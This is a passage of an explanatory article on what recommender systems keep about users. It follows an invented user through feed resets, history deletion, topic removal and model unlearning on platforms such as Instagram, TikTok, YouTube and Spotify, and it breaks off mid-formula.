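# Asking a recommender system to forget: feed resets, topic removal and what trained models keep

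## What does a recommender keep about a person?

A recommender is a system that chooses and orders items for each user, such as the videos in a feed, the songs in a playlist or the products on a shop's front page. Large recommenders rely mostly on records of what people watch, skip, like and buy. The platform trains models on these records to predict what each person will do next. Many platforms also give users some control, which may include resetting their feed, deleting single entries from their history or asking for less of a subject. The effect of such a request depends on what the recommender keeps and in what form.

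People have ordinary reasons to ask a recommender to forget something. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) imagines someone who spends two weeks reading and watching everything about an illness because a friend is waiting for test results. The results are reassuring and both people move on, but the feed may keep recommending content about the illness. A person can finish a video out of enjoyment, out of fear, or to check whether it is true, and a recommender cannot reliably tell which from watch time alone.

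Hanna, an invented user, watched about 200 weight-loss videos on a short-video app over two weeks in January, including fasting schedules, calorie counts and before-and-after clips. In February she wants them gone.

### One view, followed through the system

On a Tuesday evening, Hanna watches one of those videos, forty seconds on fasting, to the end. The app logs her user number, the video's number, the time, the seconds watched, and whether she liked the video, shared it or opened the author's profile. Each recorded act is called an interaction, and the stored list of them is her interaction record. If the app's settings include a watch history, she can see some or all of the record there.

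The view then joins the history that the models use to build her next feed. X (formerly Twitter) fetches a user's recent likes, replies and shares for every For You feed request, according to its documentation as of May 2026. Some systems keep two lists. The ranking model in *HeMix* (2026) uses a long-term history and a separate list of the current day's interactions, so the fasting video would count as today's behaviour on Tuesday and as history after that.

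The model in *MUSE* (2025), which ranks display advertising on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, draws on up to 100,000 past interactions per user. For each candidate ad, it searches that history for the most similar items and bases its prediction on them. With a design like this, Hanna can't count on months of cookery and football videos to cancel out the weight-loss videos she watched in January. Whenever the system scores a weight-loss item, the search will find those January videos because they are the closest match.

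The same view adds to a set of counters, such as videos finished this week or minutes spent on this author. It also moves Hanna's embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that places a user or an item in a space where similar things lie close together. In the simplest possible version, the app would take the embeddings of her last *n* videos and average them:

u = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

When *n* is 1,000, one fasting video makes up only a thousandth of Hanna's position, but 200 make up a fifth. Real systems replace the average with a neural network that also accounts for order, watch time and the type of action.

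Recommender systems also tend to have more than one embedding per person. *Mosaic* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, builds them from lists of things a user liked, counters over 1, 7 and 28 days, and histories that combine actions from several parts of its products in chronological order. One product surface has 37 such embeddings, which many ranking models can reuse. Meta computes some embeddings when a request arrives and caches the results for two hours. It computes others in recurring batches over the whole user population and stores the results until the next batch.

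Many platforms also use a person's behaviour to derive topic labels or scores, called inferred interests. Consumer Reports points readers to a menu where Instagram lists the advertising topics it associates with them. After a fortnight of fasting videos, "weight loss" could well be on Hanna's list. A recommender doesn't need such labels, though. X's ranking model uses the engagement history itself, with no hand-built features, so it can pick up such a pattern even if nothing in the system is labelled "weight loss".

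Finally the view turns up in a training batch, a bundle of logged examples that a program uses to adjust a model. Suppose the model had put a 30 per cent chance on Hanna finishing the fasting video. She finished it. The program works out which way each of the model's numbers would have to move for the prediction to come out higher, and moves each one slightly in that direction:

new weight = old weight − η × g

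Here *g* is the slope of the prediction error with respect to that weight, and η is a small step size. These shared weights serve all users and include the item embeddings. Platforms can repeat the process as often as every hour, as Meta (2023) reported for Explore, Instagram's discovery page. After the step, no weight is marked as Hanna's, and the next batch changes the same weights again.

### How the feed gets built

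No platform can run its best model on billions of items each time someone opens an app, so recommenders narrow the selection in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists the usual stages as candidate generation (also called retrieval), ranking and re-ranking. On Explore, according to Meta's description *Instagram Explore AI system* (updated June 2026), retrieval fetches up to 1,500 photos and videos, a light model cuts them to 100, and a heavier model orders those. One common retrieval method is the two-tower model, in which one neural network turns a user's data into an embedding and another does the same for an item. Training pulls the two embeddings together when the user engages with the item. At request time, the system looks up the items whose embeddings are nearest to the user's. Meta's 2023 account also describes a more direct method, which takes the items a person liked, saved or shared and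 fetches the nearest neighbours of each. Hanna's old likes can bring in new weight-loss videos this way without the system using her embedding or any topic label.

Ranking then predicts, for each candidate, how likely the user is to do various things with it, and adds the predictions up. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, give the formula for Instagram's feed, leaving some refinements aside:

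s(c) = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c) + …

Each *p* is a predicted response to candidate *c*, such as the chance of a like or the expected viewing time, and each *w* is the weight given to that response. X uses the same kind of sum, with negative weights on blocks, mutes and reports. Re-ranking then applies further rules, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen.

The learned part relies largely on collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's behaviour from patterns across many people. If users who watch marathon-training videos also tend to watch fasting videos, the model will place the two kinds close together and start recommending fasting videos to people who have only watched marathon training. Nobody has to label the videos for this to happen. Hanna contributed to this pattern in January, when she watched fasting clips between her usual running videos. Training on those sessions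 moved the two groups slightly closer together for everyone.

Her views also affect what other people see more crudely, through totals. Meta's list of signals for Explore includes how many people have watched more than 95 per cent of a video and how many comments a post has received. In its general overview of ranking, Meta says that a post will appear higher in a person's feed if many people have responded positively to it or to similar posts. One person's view barely affects the totals for a video with ten million views, but it matters quite a lot to the totals and embedding of a video with thirty.

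### What the system reads and what it has learned

Some of what the platform holds about Hanna is input that the software reads when it builds her feed: her history, counters, embeddings and topic labels. If engineers gave the software an empty history, her next feed would change at once, with no retraining. The rest is in the shared weights, which training has already fixed by the time she opens the app. X has published a small trained version of its feed model as a file of about 3 gigabytes, which anyone can download and run on a history of their choosing. The file contains no list of what particular users watched, but its numbers were learned from their behaviour.

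Some recommenders also store information about individual users in the trained model itself. Explore's older retrieval method learned an embedding for each user ID during training. One of the four model families in Mosaic relies on lookup tables, with hundreds of gigabytes of learned numbers, to memorise individual users' fine-grained preferences. Clearing a user's history does not by itself reset these numbers.

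Instagram's feed can use many separate inputs to recommend posts. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, also from June 2026, covers only suggested posts. Posts from accounts the user follows go through a different system, documented in *Instagram Feed AI system*. For suggested posts, several models work together, each predicting something different, and Meta gives a sample of the signals behind each prediction. The signals for predicting how long someone will stay in reels (Instagram's short videos) after tapping one include how often the person opened reels in the past 7 days and how much time they spent on the author over the past 84 days. Another prediction uses the number of reels viewed in the past 12 hours. Others use the list of posts the person has reshared, or how often other viewers went on to visit the author's profile.

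Because of these windows, part of the system forgets without anyone asking. If Hanna stops watching weight-loss videos on 31 January, a 7-day counter no longer includes any a week later, but an 84-day counter of time spent on a fasting coach still includes some time from January until late April. Meta states no window for a list of past reshares.

Some of what the system keeps about a person isn't tied to a topic. Chen and colleagues compared the feed's predictions with stored rates of each viewer's past behaviour. Predictions that a viewer would like a post had a rank correlation of 0.69 with that viewer's past like rate, where 1 would mean both ranked every case in the same order. For following an account, the correlation was only 0.15. So a good part of the like prediction reflects how often the person likes posts in general, whatever the post is about. If Hanna liked a great many videos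 in January, her like rate rose, which changes how much likes count against other signals in her feed, for posts about football as much as for posts about fasting. A request to remove "weight loss" would not obviously change that rate.

Features other than the feed also use these data. Meta (2025) reported that Instagram had more than 1,000 models in production. They rank posts, comments and notifications, and suggest whom to tag.

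### Four acts that all get called forgetting

When Hanna says she wants the weight-loss videos gone, she could be asking for any of four things.

A feed reset makes the recommender treat a person as a new user, whether or not the platform deletes any data. The platform could simply ignore everything recorded before the reset. Meta announced Instagram's version in *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024). It offers a fresh start in the feed, Reels and Explore, but Fortune (2024) reported that it would not delete the user's data from the app.

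Topic removal is a request to stop recommending a subject, which the user identifies by label, keyword or free text. It often adds data rather than deleting it. On X, a muted keyword is an extra entry in the user's settings, and a filter drops matching posts before the model scores anything. The engagement history behind the recommendations doesn't change. If an app deletes the label "weight loss" but keeps the January views it came from, it may well derive the label again.

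Record deletion means erasing stored interactions from the platform's databases. Thorough deletion also removes the copies, which in a system like Meta's include cached embeddings, embeddings from the last batch, and logged examples waiting for the next round of training.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. It is the only one of the four that directly alters the shared weights, and an ordinary user cannot check whether it has happened.

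The table shows which stores each act can touch in principle. What platforms actually do is often less.

| Store | Feed reset | Topic removal | Record deletion | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction record | Not necessarily | No | Yes | No |
| History and counters read for each feed | Yes | Partly, if the app skips entries on the topic | Yes, after recomputing | No |
| User embeddings | Yes | Partly, if their inputs change | Yes, after recomputing | Only those learned in training |
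| Inferred interests | Yes | Yes | Only if the app derives them afresh | No |
| Item totals (views, likes) | No | No | Only after a recount | No |
| Shared weights | No | No | No | Yes |

Which column Hanna needs depends on what bothers her. If it is the videos, the rows that the software reads for each feed probably matter most. Removing her small effect on the shared weights would hardly change what she sees, since many other people's viewing has also trained the model to link fasting videos with running videos. She may instead mind that the platform still has a record of a bad fortnight, or that a model still carries some trace of it. A feed reset would not help with that, because her feed could look new while all 200 views remained in the database, available for the next training run.

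## What does a platform erase when a user resets the feed or clears the history?

A platform usually erases less than the name of the button suggests. Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat let users reset the whole feed, while YouTube, Netflix and Spotify let them remove items from their history one at a time or in bulk. Most of these controls change which data the recommender uses, but the platform often keeps the data.

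### Resetting the whole feed

Instagram's control is labelled "Reset suggested content". Meta says that after the reset, personalisation starts again from what the person does next. During the reset, people can review the accounts they follow and unfollow some, but Instagram doesn't unfollow any automatically.

Meta's announcement left out ads and stored data. Morris (2024) reported in *Instagram feed filled with junk?* that the reset would not change how the company serves ads. Social Media Today found from the reset screens that Instagram would keep a person's activity and interest information for ad targeting. So if Hanna resets Instagram in February, she could get a feed with no diet videos but still see an advert for a fasting app. She would also lose the running and cookery recommendations she liked, and she can't undo the reset.

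It is a little hard to tell how prominent the reset still is. Neither Meta's *User Control*, a list of settings updated in March 2026, nor the June 2026 description of Instagram's suggested posts mentions it. These omissions probably don't mean Meta has withdrawn it, since Meta calls the March list a snapshot and Trattner was still discussing the reset in November 2026.

TikTok introduced "Refresh your For You feed" in March 2023. Grover and Wang, two of the company's product heads, wrote that people would see the feed "as if they just signed up for TikTok". Settings that a user has already turned on and accounts they follow stay in place. According to the in-app screens reproduced by Dave's Computer Tips, TikTok starts the new feed with popular videos, leaves the Following feed, profile and inbox unchanged, and warns that the user cannot undo the refresh. Users can repeat it, though, according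 to Tom's Guide's *Bored of your TikTok For You page?*. On the same screens, TikTok tells users that new activity will personalise their ads "if relevant", but not whether the ad system drops what it had learned before.

Snapchat is more open about the limits of its reset. *Reset your algorithm*, a guide from the Irish internet-safety programme Webwise, reports the company's explanation that most, but not all, of the signals behind its public feeds will reset. For instance, users may still see material tailored to their demographic group.

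### Ignoring old data or deleting them

An engineer could build a reset in two ways. One is to delete the old interactions from the database and recompute whatever depends on them. The other is to keep everything, store the date of the reset, and from then on pass the recommender only what came later:

H_feed = { i ∈ H : tᵢ > T }

Here *H* is the full interaction record, *tᵢ* is the time of interaction *i*, and *T* is the moment of the reset. If Hanna resets her feed on 10 February, all 200 of her January views came before *T*, so the recommender receives an empty list. The views are still in *H*, where the ad system can use them. On the day of the reset, her feed looks the same under both designs, so she can't tell which one the platform uses.

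A platform that uses a cut-off can later move *T* back, let it expire after a few months, or apply it to the feed but not to notifications. Deletion prevents this if it also covers backups and copies. With either design, the platform also has to update anything it computed before the reset. An 84-day counter, for example, has to restart from *T* even if the platform has deleted the underlying rows.

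Instagram's reset seems to delete no data and only stop the use of previously collected data to suggest posts. Smartprix's *How To Reset Suggested Content On Instagram?*, which goes through the screens, describes it this way. The continued ad targeting also fits, since the ad system couldn't keep using activity that Instagram had erased. This is an inference from how-to guides and screenshots, and Meta's announcement doesn't describe the mechanism.

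The clearest statement about what TikTok's refresh erases comes from Salvatore Romano of AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates recommendation algorithms. He told the Mozilla Foundation in an interview that the refresh deletes no data from TikTok's servers. In his account, TikTok serves fresh recommendations for a certain period and then returns to "the old stuff you used to like". TikTok's own wording sounds much more final. Besides the phrase about having just signed up, *Control your scroll*, a TikTok leaflet from Netsafe, says that it is easy to "completely reset" the feed.

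These accounts don't conflict about stored data, because TikTok's two statements are about what people see, and TikTok doesn't promise deletion in either. They do conflict about what happens later. If TikTok really treated Hanna as a new user, weight-loss videos would appear regularly in her feed again only if she responded to them again. According to Romano, TikTok can bring them back by using her old preferences, which would make the cut-off temporary.

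The interview doesn't describe a test of this. Seeing a few fasting videos in April wouldn't settle the question either, because Hanna might have lingered on one in March without noticing. A fair test would compare a refreshed account with a new one, with both used identically from then on. Romano advises anyone who wants a true fresh start to open another account, which seems safer given how little TikTok has stated.

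Meta also lets users clear the information that other companies' apps and websites send it about their activity. Consumer Reports' *Instagram Privacy Settings You Should Change Right Now* explains that clearing disconnects the data from the person's account but doesn't delete it. Meta can no longer use the data to target ads, but it keeps a copy for the analytics reports it provides to websites and advertisers. If Hanna looked at diet plans in an online shop in January and the shop reported it, Meta would still hold a record of the visit after she pressed "Clear". New reports would also keep arriving unless she used a second setting to disconnect future activity.

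### Clearing the history, in whole or in part

YouTube comes closest to deletion in the ordinary sense. Google's *View, delete, or turn on or off watch history* says that users can delete one video or many at once, and that YouTube won't base future recommendations on the deleted items. Deleting in bulk also removes the searches from the same period. Users can also turn the history off, which stops new videos from being added. This setting also applies to YouTube Music on the same account, according to Google's *How to view, delete, or pause watch history in YouTube Music*.

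YouTube can also delete old entries automatically, after 3, 18 or 36 months. TechPP (2022) reported that new accounts start with the 36-month setting. That default is of little use to Hanna, because her bad fortnight would stay in the history for three years.

Even after a user deletes their whole history, YouTube can base recommendations on other data. Webwise notes that likes also affect recommendations, and that YouTube may draw on activity elsewhere in a person's Google account. If Hanna deletes all 200 videos from her history but liked 40 of them, she also has to remove those likes to stop them from counting. Google doesn't say how soon recommendations will change, and its help page covers the history but not the models already trained on it.

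TikTok also has a watch-history control, separate from the feed refresh. Search Engine Journal reported in 2023 that users can delete some or all of the videos in their watch history, which also stops those videos from counting towards future recommendations. This may suit Hanna better than a refresh because she could remove the fasting clips and keep the running videos, though she would have to select 200 clips by hand.

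Netflix uses the word "hide". After someone hides a title, according to the confirmation message quoted by WhistleOut, it will stop showing up as watched within 24 hours and Netflix will no longer use it for recommendations, unless the person watches it again. The message includes no promise to delete the underlying record. People can hide one title or everything at once, but they lose their place in any series they haven't finished, according to ExpressVPN. Hiding may well be a filter like a date cut-off, but applied to titles.

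Spotify has documented such a filter in more detail than the others. The idea came from an engineer whose weekly recommendations were full of ambient piano because sleep music made up more than 30 per cent of the engineer's listening. In February 2023 the company added a button to exclude a playlist from the "taste profile", its name for what influences a listener's recommendations. According to Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), a few core systems hold each user's recent listens, top tracks and artists, embeddings and actions in the app. When someone excludes a playlist, these systems act as though its plays had never happened. Home, Search, Radio and the weekly recommendations draw on these systems, so the teams behind them didn't have to change anything.

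The plays are still stored, however. Recently Played can fetch the unfiltered data, because it should list everything the user played, while other parts of the app can leave those plays out.

The button also took effect in different data stores at different times. In Spotify's first trial with users, the exclusion covered only the user embeddings and one personalised playlist. Over the following months, engineers extended it to recent listening, top tracks and artists, and interactions. Listeners in the trial would have seen much the same button as later users, although it covered less of their data.

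Spotify decided to exclude past plays as well as future ones. Suppose someone plays 100 tracks a week, 30 of them from a sleep playlist. After a year, the history holds 5,200 plays, including 1,560 from that playlist. If the listener then excluded the playlist and Spotify ignored only new plays from it, the old ones would still make up 1,560 of 7,020 plays six months later. That is 22 per cent of the history, assuming that all plays count equally, and the listener would reasonably conclude that the button didn't work.

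The exclusion also covers only plays from the chosen playlist, so the same song still counts if the person plays it from somewhere else. Spotify later extended the control to individual tracks, and users can reverse both kinds of exclusion from the same menu. In its announcements, the company says that excluding a track will "lessen the impact" of past and future streams, which is a weaker claim than its engineers' account that excluded streams are treated as if they had never happened.

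In March 2026 Spotify announced an editable Taste Profile. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Spotify tests Taste Profile for Premium users in NZ* that it was starting to reach paying listeners in New Zealand that April. The profile describes a listener's tastes and habits and lets them ask for more or less of something on the home page. Such a request adds an instruction to what Spotify holds, so it is more like topic removal than clearing a history.

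The table compares the controls. A dash means that the sources named above give no answer.

| Control | What stops counting | What stays | How soon | Can the user undo it? | What the company leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: reset suggested content | Past activity, for suggestions in Explore, Reels and the feed | Follows, stored data, ad targeting | – | No | How the reset works inside the system |
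| TikTok: refresh For You feed | Past activity, for the For You feed | Follows, profile, inbox, existing settings | – | No, but they can repeat it | Whether data remain, and whether old interests return |
| TikTok: delete watch history | The deleted videos | Videos not selected | – | – | What happens to copies |
| Snapchat: reset suggested content | Most signals behind public feeds | Some signals, including demographics | – | – | The full list of what stays |
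| YouTube: delete watch history | The deleted videos, plus searches if deleted in bulk | Likes, other Google activity | – | – | Effect on trained models |
| Netflix: hide titles | The hidden titles | Titles not hidden | Within 24 hours | Only by watching again | Whether the record itself goes |
| Spotify: exclude playlist or track | Its past and future plays | Liked songs, Recently Played | – | Yes | How far "lessen" goes |
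| Meta: clear off-platform activity | The data's use for targeted ads | A copy for analytics | – | – | How long Meta keeps the copy |

### Does a reset bring back what the user had rejected?

Hanna may have spent two weeks tapping "Not interested" on fasting coaches before she finds the reset. Those taps are also data about her, and a reset could erase them along with her viewing history.

In its June 2026 description of suggested posts on Instagram, Meta explains that after a user taps "Not interested", the system stops suggesting posts from that author and tries to rank similar content lower. Users can also look up the posts they have marked. TechWiser (2025) reported that the reset makes Instagram forget these marks, along with everything it learned from likes, comments and searches. If so, the coaches Hanna had removed could reappear the next day. This isn't certain, because TechWiser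 is a how-to site and Meta's announcement doesn't address the point. It is safer for anyone resetting Instagram to assume that the marks are gone and be ready to make them again.

TikTok's promise not to override existing settings clearly protects a list of filtered words, but a "not interested" tap may not count as a setting. According to Webwise, Snapchat says that after a reset, people may still see content or creators they have "followed, blocked or disliked". Taken literally, this would mean that blocked creators can reappear. Snapchat more likely means that it keeps those choices as signals, which would help keep blocked creators out of the feed.

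Trattner argues that a person can want the system to learn new interests and still want it to stop rebuilding one they have rejected. A reset that erases the rejections makes it harder to have both. Hanna watched the fasting videos in a low mood, but she rejected them deliberately. If the reset erases her rejections along with her viewing history, it removes the only part of her record in which she told the app what she wanted.

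### What fills a fresh feed

After a reset, the recommender has to choose items for someone whose past behaviour it can't use. Engineers call this the cold-start problem, and it also arises with new users. The usual solution is to show items that many other people like and track how the user responds. In the Mozilla interview, Romano said TikTok starts new users on general viral videos and learns from what they like, share, look up or, most tellingly, watch twice.

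Netflix asks new members to pick a few titles they like. Those who skip this step get a diverse and popular selection. Netflix also uses the person's preferred languages, device and time of day, but not their age or gender. The same process applies to a new profile in an existing account, so adding a profile is probably Netflix's closest equivalent to a full reset. Once the person starts watching, what they watch replaces the initial choices, and recent viewing counts more than older viewing.

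A feed can run on little data. Snapchat users can switch off personalisation of the public feeds, and the app then recommends content from basic data such as the phone's language, the user's age and the country. *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (Bell, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that Meta had also introduced an off switch on Instagram, for teenagers in the United States, under a settlement with state attorneys general.

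Unlike the other platforms, YouTube shows no recommendations on the home page if a user clears the watch history and turns it off.

Unlike a new user, a person who has reset Instagram still follows the accounts they followed before. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues point out in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* that most social media services ask newcomers to start by choosing whom to follow or befriend, though TikTok doesn't rely on this. Meta lists the accounts a person follows among the factors behind Instagram's suggested posts. If Hanna still follows three fasting coaches, their posts can keep appearing in her feed, and those follows give the recommender a strong signal about what else to suggest. Reviewing the follow list during the reset may therefore matter more than the reset itself.

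Some other traces come from outside the interaction record. Meta lists the type of phone as one of its signals. Instagram can also estimate where someone is from their internet address and Wi-Fi connection, according to Consumer Reports, even if they have denied it access to GPS. It uses the contacts on a person's phone to suggest accounts to follow, and it keeps contacts it has already uploaded until the person deletes them through a web browser. If Hanna's contacts include a colleague who runs a diet account, Instagram could suggest that account to her again.

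The first few videos after a reset also count for much more than usual. In the simple average from the previous section, it took 200 weight-loss videos to make up a fifth of Hanna's position. After a reset, the average starts from nothing. Diet videos are popular in the new year, so a feed of popular items may well contain some. If Hanna finishes two of them among her first ten videos, they will again make up a fifth of her position.

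## What does a platform do when a user asks to see no more of a topic?

The platform usually stores the request as an extra instruction and applies it the next time it builds the feed. Unlike a reset, this lets Hanna ask for fewer weight-loss videos and keep the running and cookery. But the platform has to work out which videos she means and how far down to rank them, while her history still contains 200 views of weight-loss videos.

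Requests to see no more of a topic matter more now that feeds depend less on whom people follow. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, describes this change in a statement reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. TikTok built its main feed on recommendations from the start, and YouTube switched in 2016. Instagram put recommended posts at the end of the feed in 2020 and mixed them in in 2021, and X and Threads (Meta's text-based app) followed in 2023. People tired of a subject could once unfollow the accounts that posted about it, but they often can't if most of their feed comes from accounts they never chose to follow.

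### A list of interests to edit

Meta's main control of this kind is "Your Algorithm". According to Social Media Today, Instagram began testing it for Reels in October 2025, then extended it to Explore in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. All US Instagram users had it for Reels by December 2025. Facebook's version, which also accepts requests in the user's own words, followed on 13 October 2026.

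On Reels, an icon in the top-right corner opens a panel of interest categories. Users can add or remove categories and view sample videos for each, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*. Instagram creates the initial list from the user's activity in the app, and Facebook does the same. If Hanna opens the panel in February, she will probably find "weight loss" or a similar category.

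The sample videos are useful because a label can cover more or less than a reader expects. "Wellness" might mean fasting schedules or yoga. TikTok has a similar control, Manage Topics, with an information button next to each topic. AIChief's *Social Media's New Era* gives the example of "Creative arts", which TikTok explains as painting, drawing, graphic design and art tutorials. A category that broad is too imprecise for Hanna. If the nearest one is fitness in general, she would lose the running videos too by turning it down. Even a narrower label doesn't settle which videos count as part of the topic.

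The app could derive a deleted label again from the January views, so to make the removal last, the platform has to store a "no" against the topic and check for it whenever it updates the list or builds a feed.

In *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that when a user adds an interest rather than removing one, Meta gives it extra weight for a limited period. This makes sense because the user may have no history with the new topic. Suppose Hanna adds "swimming" but has never watched a swimming video. Nothing in her history favours swimming videos, so without a boost the recommender would rank running videos above them every time. With a boost she sees some, and if she watches them, those interactions can keep swimming videos in her feed after the boost ends. If she ignores them, she will probably see fewer over time.

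Unlike a newly added interest, one that the user wants removed already has many interactions behind it, and the recommender will keep bringing the topic back for as long as it uses them. A short boost may be enough to add swimming to the feed, but weight loss would return once a short penalty ended.

### From a sentence to a setting

On Facebook, Hanna could type: "I'm done with diet stuff, but keep the running." The ranking software described earlier orders videos by adding up numbers, so it can't use this sentence as it stands. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can translate it into a more regular form, perhaps like this:

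- less of: dieting, fasting, calorie counting
- keep: running
- until: no end date

Next, the platform has to find the videos that match. If it has already labelled every video by topic, it can compare labels. It could also turn "dieting" into an embedding and measure how close each video lies to it:

match if sim(q, v) > θ

Here *q* is the embedding of the request, *v* is the embedding of a video, *sim* measures how close the two embeddings are, and θ is a threshold the engineers choose. Suppose a fasting schedule scores 0.86, a before-and-after clip 0.78, a "what I eat in a day" video 0.61 and a talk on marathon nutrition 0.58. With a threshold of 0.60, the first three count as diet videos. At 0.55, the marathon talk does too, even though Hanna asked to keep videos about running. She never sees the threshold, and her request doesn't determine what it should be.

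Mosseri has argued that language models make this control possible. In AIChief's paraphrase, the older ranking technology was opaque to users, whereas language models can explain why a post appears and let people say what they want. An embedding space, for example, may place hundreds of fasting videos close together without a name for the group. A language model given descriptions of a sample of them could produce the label "intermittent fasting and calorie counting". The app can then show that label in a list of interests and match typed requests against it.

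Language models already contribute to ranking in other ways. Meta lists a signal generated entirely by a language model among the inputs Instagram uses to predict how informative a post is.

Threads tried typed requests before Facebook did. Early in 2026 it introduced "Dear Algo", which let people in the United States make a request to the algorithm in a public post. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* infers that Threads must interpret the meaning of a request, because people can phrase it in many ways and a search for exact keywords would miss most of them. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says the feed should ideally change within minutes. Threads rejects some requests and labels posts that appear because of a request.

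The labels show someone who has asked for more of a subject which posts the request brought in. Hanna asked for less, and a post that Threads has left out carries no label. If she sees no fasting posts on Thursday, she can't tell whether her request worked or whether there happened to be none that day.

A public request is also awkward for anyone whose topic is sensitive. To get rid of diet posts, Hanna would have had to tell everyone who could see her profile that diet posts were a problem for her. WeRSM's *Your Social Feed Is Becoming Something You Can Negotiate* reports that Threads launched a private version, "Your Algo", on 16 June 2026.

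Facebook says it may ask follow-up questions after someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, according to a company statement quoted in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). Asking then is sensible because the reason for a tap is often unclear, and a sentence from the user can clear up some of the ambiguity. If Hanna taps "Not interested" on a fasting coach's video, she might object to fasting, to the coach, or to having seen the same clip four times this week.

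Facebook also promises that after such an answer, "your recommendations will update in real time". If they do, even hourly training would be too slow to explain the change, so it must come from something the software reads when it builds the feed. Most likely, Facebook stores an instruction alongside Hanna's history, and the unchanged models, or rules around them, take it into account.

### Where the instruction can act

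A platform could apply the instruction at any of the stages that narrow billions of items down to a feed.

The platform could start with retrieval, by skipping the fasting videos Hanna liked when it looks for items similar to her likes. Those videos would then no longer bring in new ones. A search based on her embedding may still find some fasting videos, unless the platform also recomputes the embedding without the January views.

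A platform can also filter out matching posts after retrieval, as X does with muted keywords. The filter removes everything it matches, but it can miss posts on the topic. If Hanna mutes "fasting" and "calories", a before-and-after clip captioned "six months of hard work" still gets through. An automatic topic detector would catch more of these clips. But if it recognises 90 per cent of weight-loss videos, and 40 would otherwise have reached her feed in a week, she still sees four.

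The timing of the filter affects how many videos are left to recommend. Suppose 60 of the 100 videos that Explore's light model keeps for the final ranking are about weight loss, which could easily happen with a history like Hanna's. If the filter runs at the end, it leaves 40 videos, and the light model has already discarded hundreds of running and cookery videos that could have replaced the other 60. If the filter runs before the light model, those videos can still reach the final ranking.

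The mildest option is to lower the scores of matching videos but keep them eligible for recommendation. The table shows how this would affect five videos with invented scores.

| Video | Ordinary score | Weight-loss scores × 0.8 | Weight-loss scores × 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting schedule | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Marathon training | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Before-and-after clip | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
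| Pasta recipe | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Football highlights | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A cut of 20 per cent leaves the order unchanged, so Hanna sees the same five videos in the same sequence even though the platform has, by its own definition, honoured her request. A cut of half moves the fasting schedule to third place, and she reaches it perhaps a minute later as she scrolls.

The ordinary scores start high because of Hanna's past behaviour. In Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, the ranking signals include how much a person has liked posts on a topic and how long they have spent viewing them. If a platform lowers a topic's score but keeps using signals like these, the result depends on which effect is stronger. One request might be enough for someone who watched three fasting videos, but it may not be for Hanna, who watched 200.

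TikTok acknowledges that its topic settings and keyword filters don't eliminate a subject. This is consistent with a system that lowers videos' scores or filters them imperfectly. An occasional diet video after a request therefore doesn't show that the control is broken, which makes it hard for users to tell when it is.

According to Meta, Threads also lets people create a custom feed from topics or accounts they select. Hanna could make one for running and read that instead of her main feed. Choosing what to include is easier than listing everything to exclude, but creating a custom feed doesn't change the main one.

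### How long a request lasts

Dear Algo requests last three days. With the private version on Threads, users can choose one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*. Similarly, when Facebook introduced feedback buttons in 2022, it said that "Show less" would temporarily lower a post's ranking score, as quoted in Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed*.

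Expiry is reasonable for many requests. A person who wants more football during a tournament, or no posts about a series until they have seen the last episode, would be annoyed if the instruction still applied months later. Expiry also protects people from settings they have forgotten about.

For Hanna it is the wrong default. Suppose she makes a seven-day request on 10 February in an app that uses the 84-day counter described earlier. The request ends on 17 February, but the counter includes some of her January viewing until late April. For more than two months, the app would use that viewing as evidence of her old interest, with no active request to offset it. She could renew the request each week, but that would keep reminding her of the subject she wanted to stop seeing.

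The week still helps somewhat, because the other videos she watches dilute the January views. If she watches 250 videos a week, the diet videos take about four weeks to drop out of the simple average of her last 1,000. A request would have to last at least that long to keep them from returning when it expires, and much longer on a system that searches years of history.

### What the model learns from "not interested"

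A tap on "Not interested" can immediately trigger a rule, such as Instagram's rule against suggesting more posts from the same author. It can also become a training example and change the model itself.

Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) introduced Facebook's "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, which the company had renamed "Interested" and "Not interested" by March 2025. According to Meta, "Show more" raised the score of the post and of posts like it. To do that, the system needs a way to judge which posts are alike, and one way is to train a model on the feedback.

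The difficulty is that platforms get little direct feedback. Meta explained in October 2022 that it infers what people want from billions of likes and other interactions, while the buttons let people say so directly. It also found that the two can conflict, because some people like a post and then ask to see less of that kind of thing. Hanna did much the same when she watched fasting videos to the end and then tapped "Not interested".

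If a model trains only on what people finish, her videos count as successes and the taps count for nothing. Engineers can fix this by changing the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. A simple version has one part for the items a person chose and another for those they rejected:

L = − Σ log pᵢ − λ Σ log(1 − pⱼ)

Here *pᵢ* is the model's probability of recommending an item *i* that people chose, *pⱼ* is its probability of recommending an item *j* that they rejected, and λ sets how much a rejection counts. The first sum is small when the model gave chosen items high probabilities, and the second is small when it gave rejected items low ones.

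The second part of the loss is largest for rejected videos that the model had rated highly, so training changes those predictions the most. With λ set to 1 and natural logarithms, a rejected video rated at 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, one rated at 0.3 adds 0.36, and one rated at 0.05 adds 0.05.

Now suppose Hanna finishes a fasting video and rejects it, so that it appears in both sums. For that video alone, the loss is lowest when

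p = 1 / (1 + λ)

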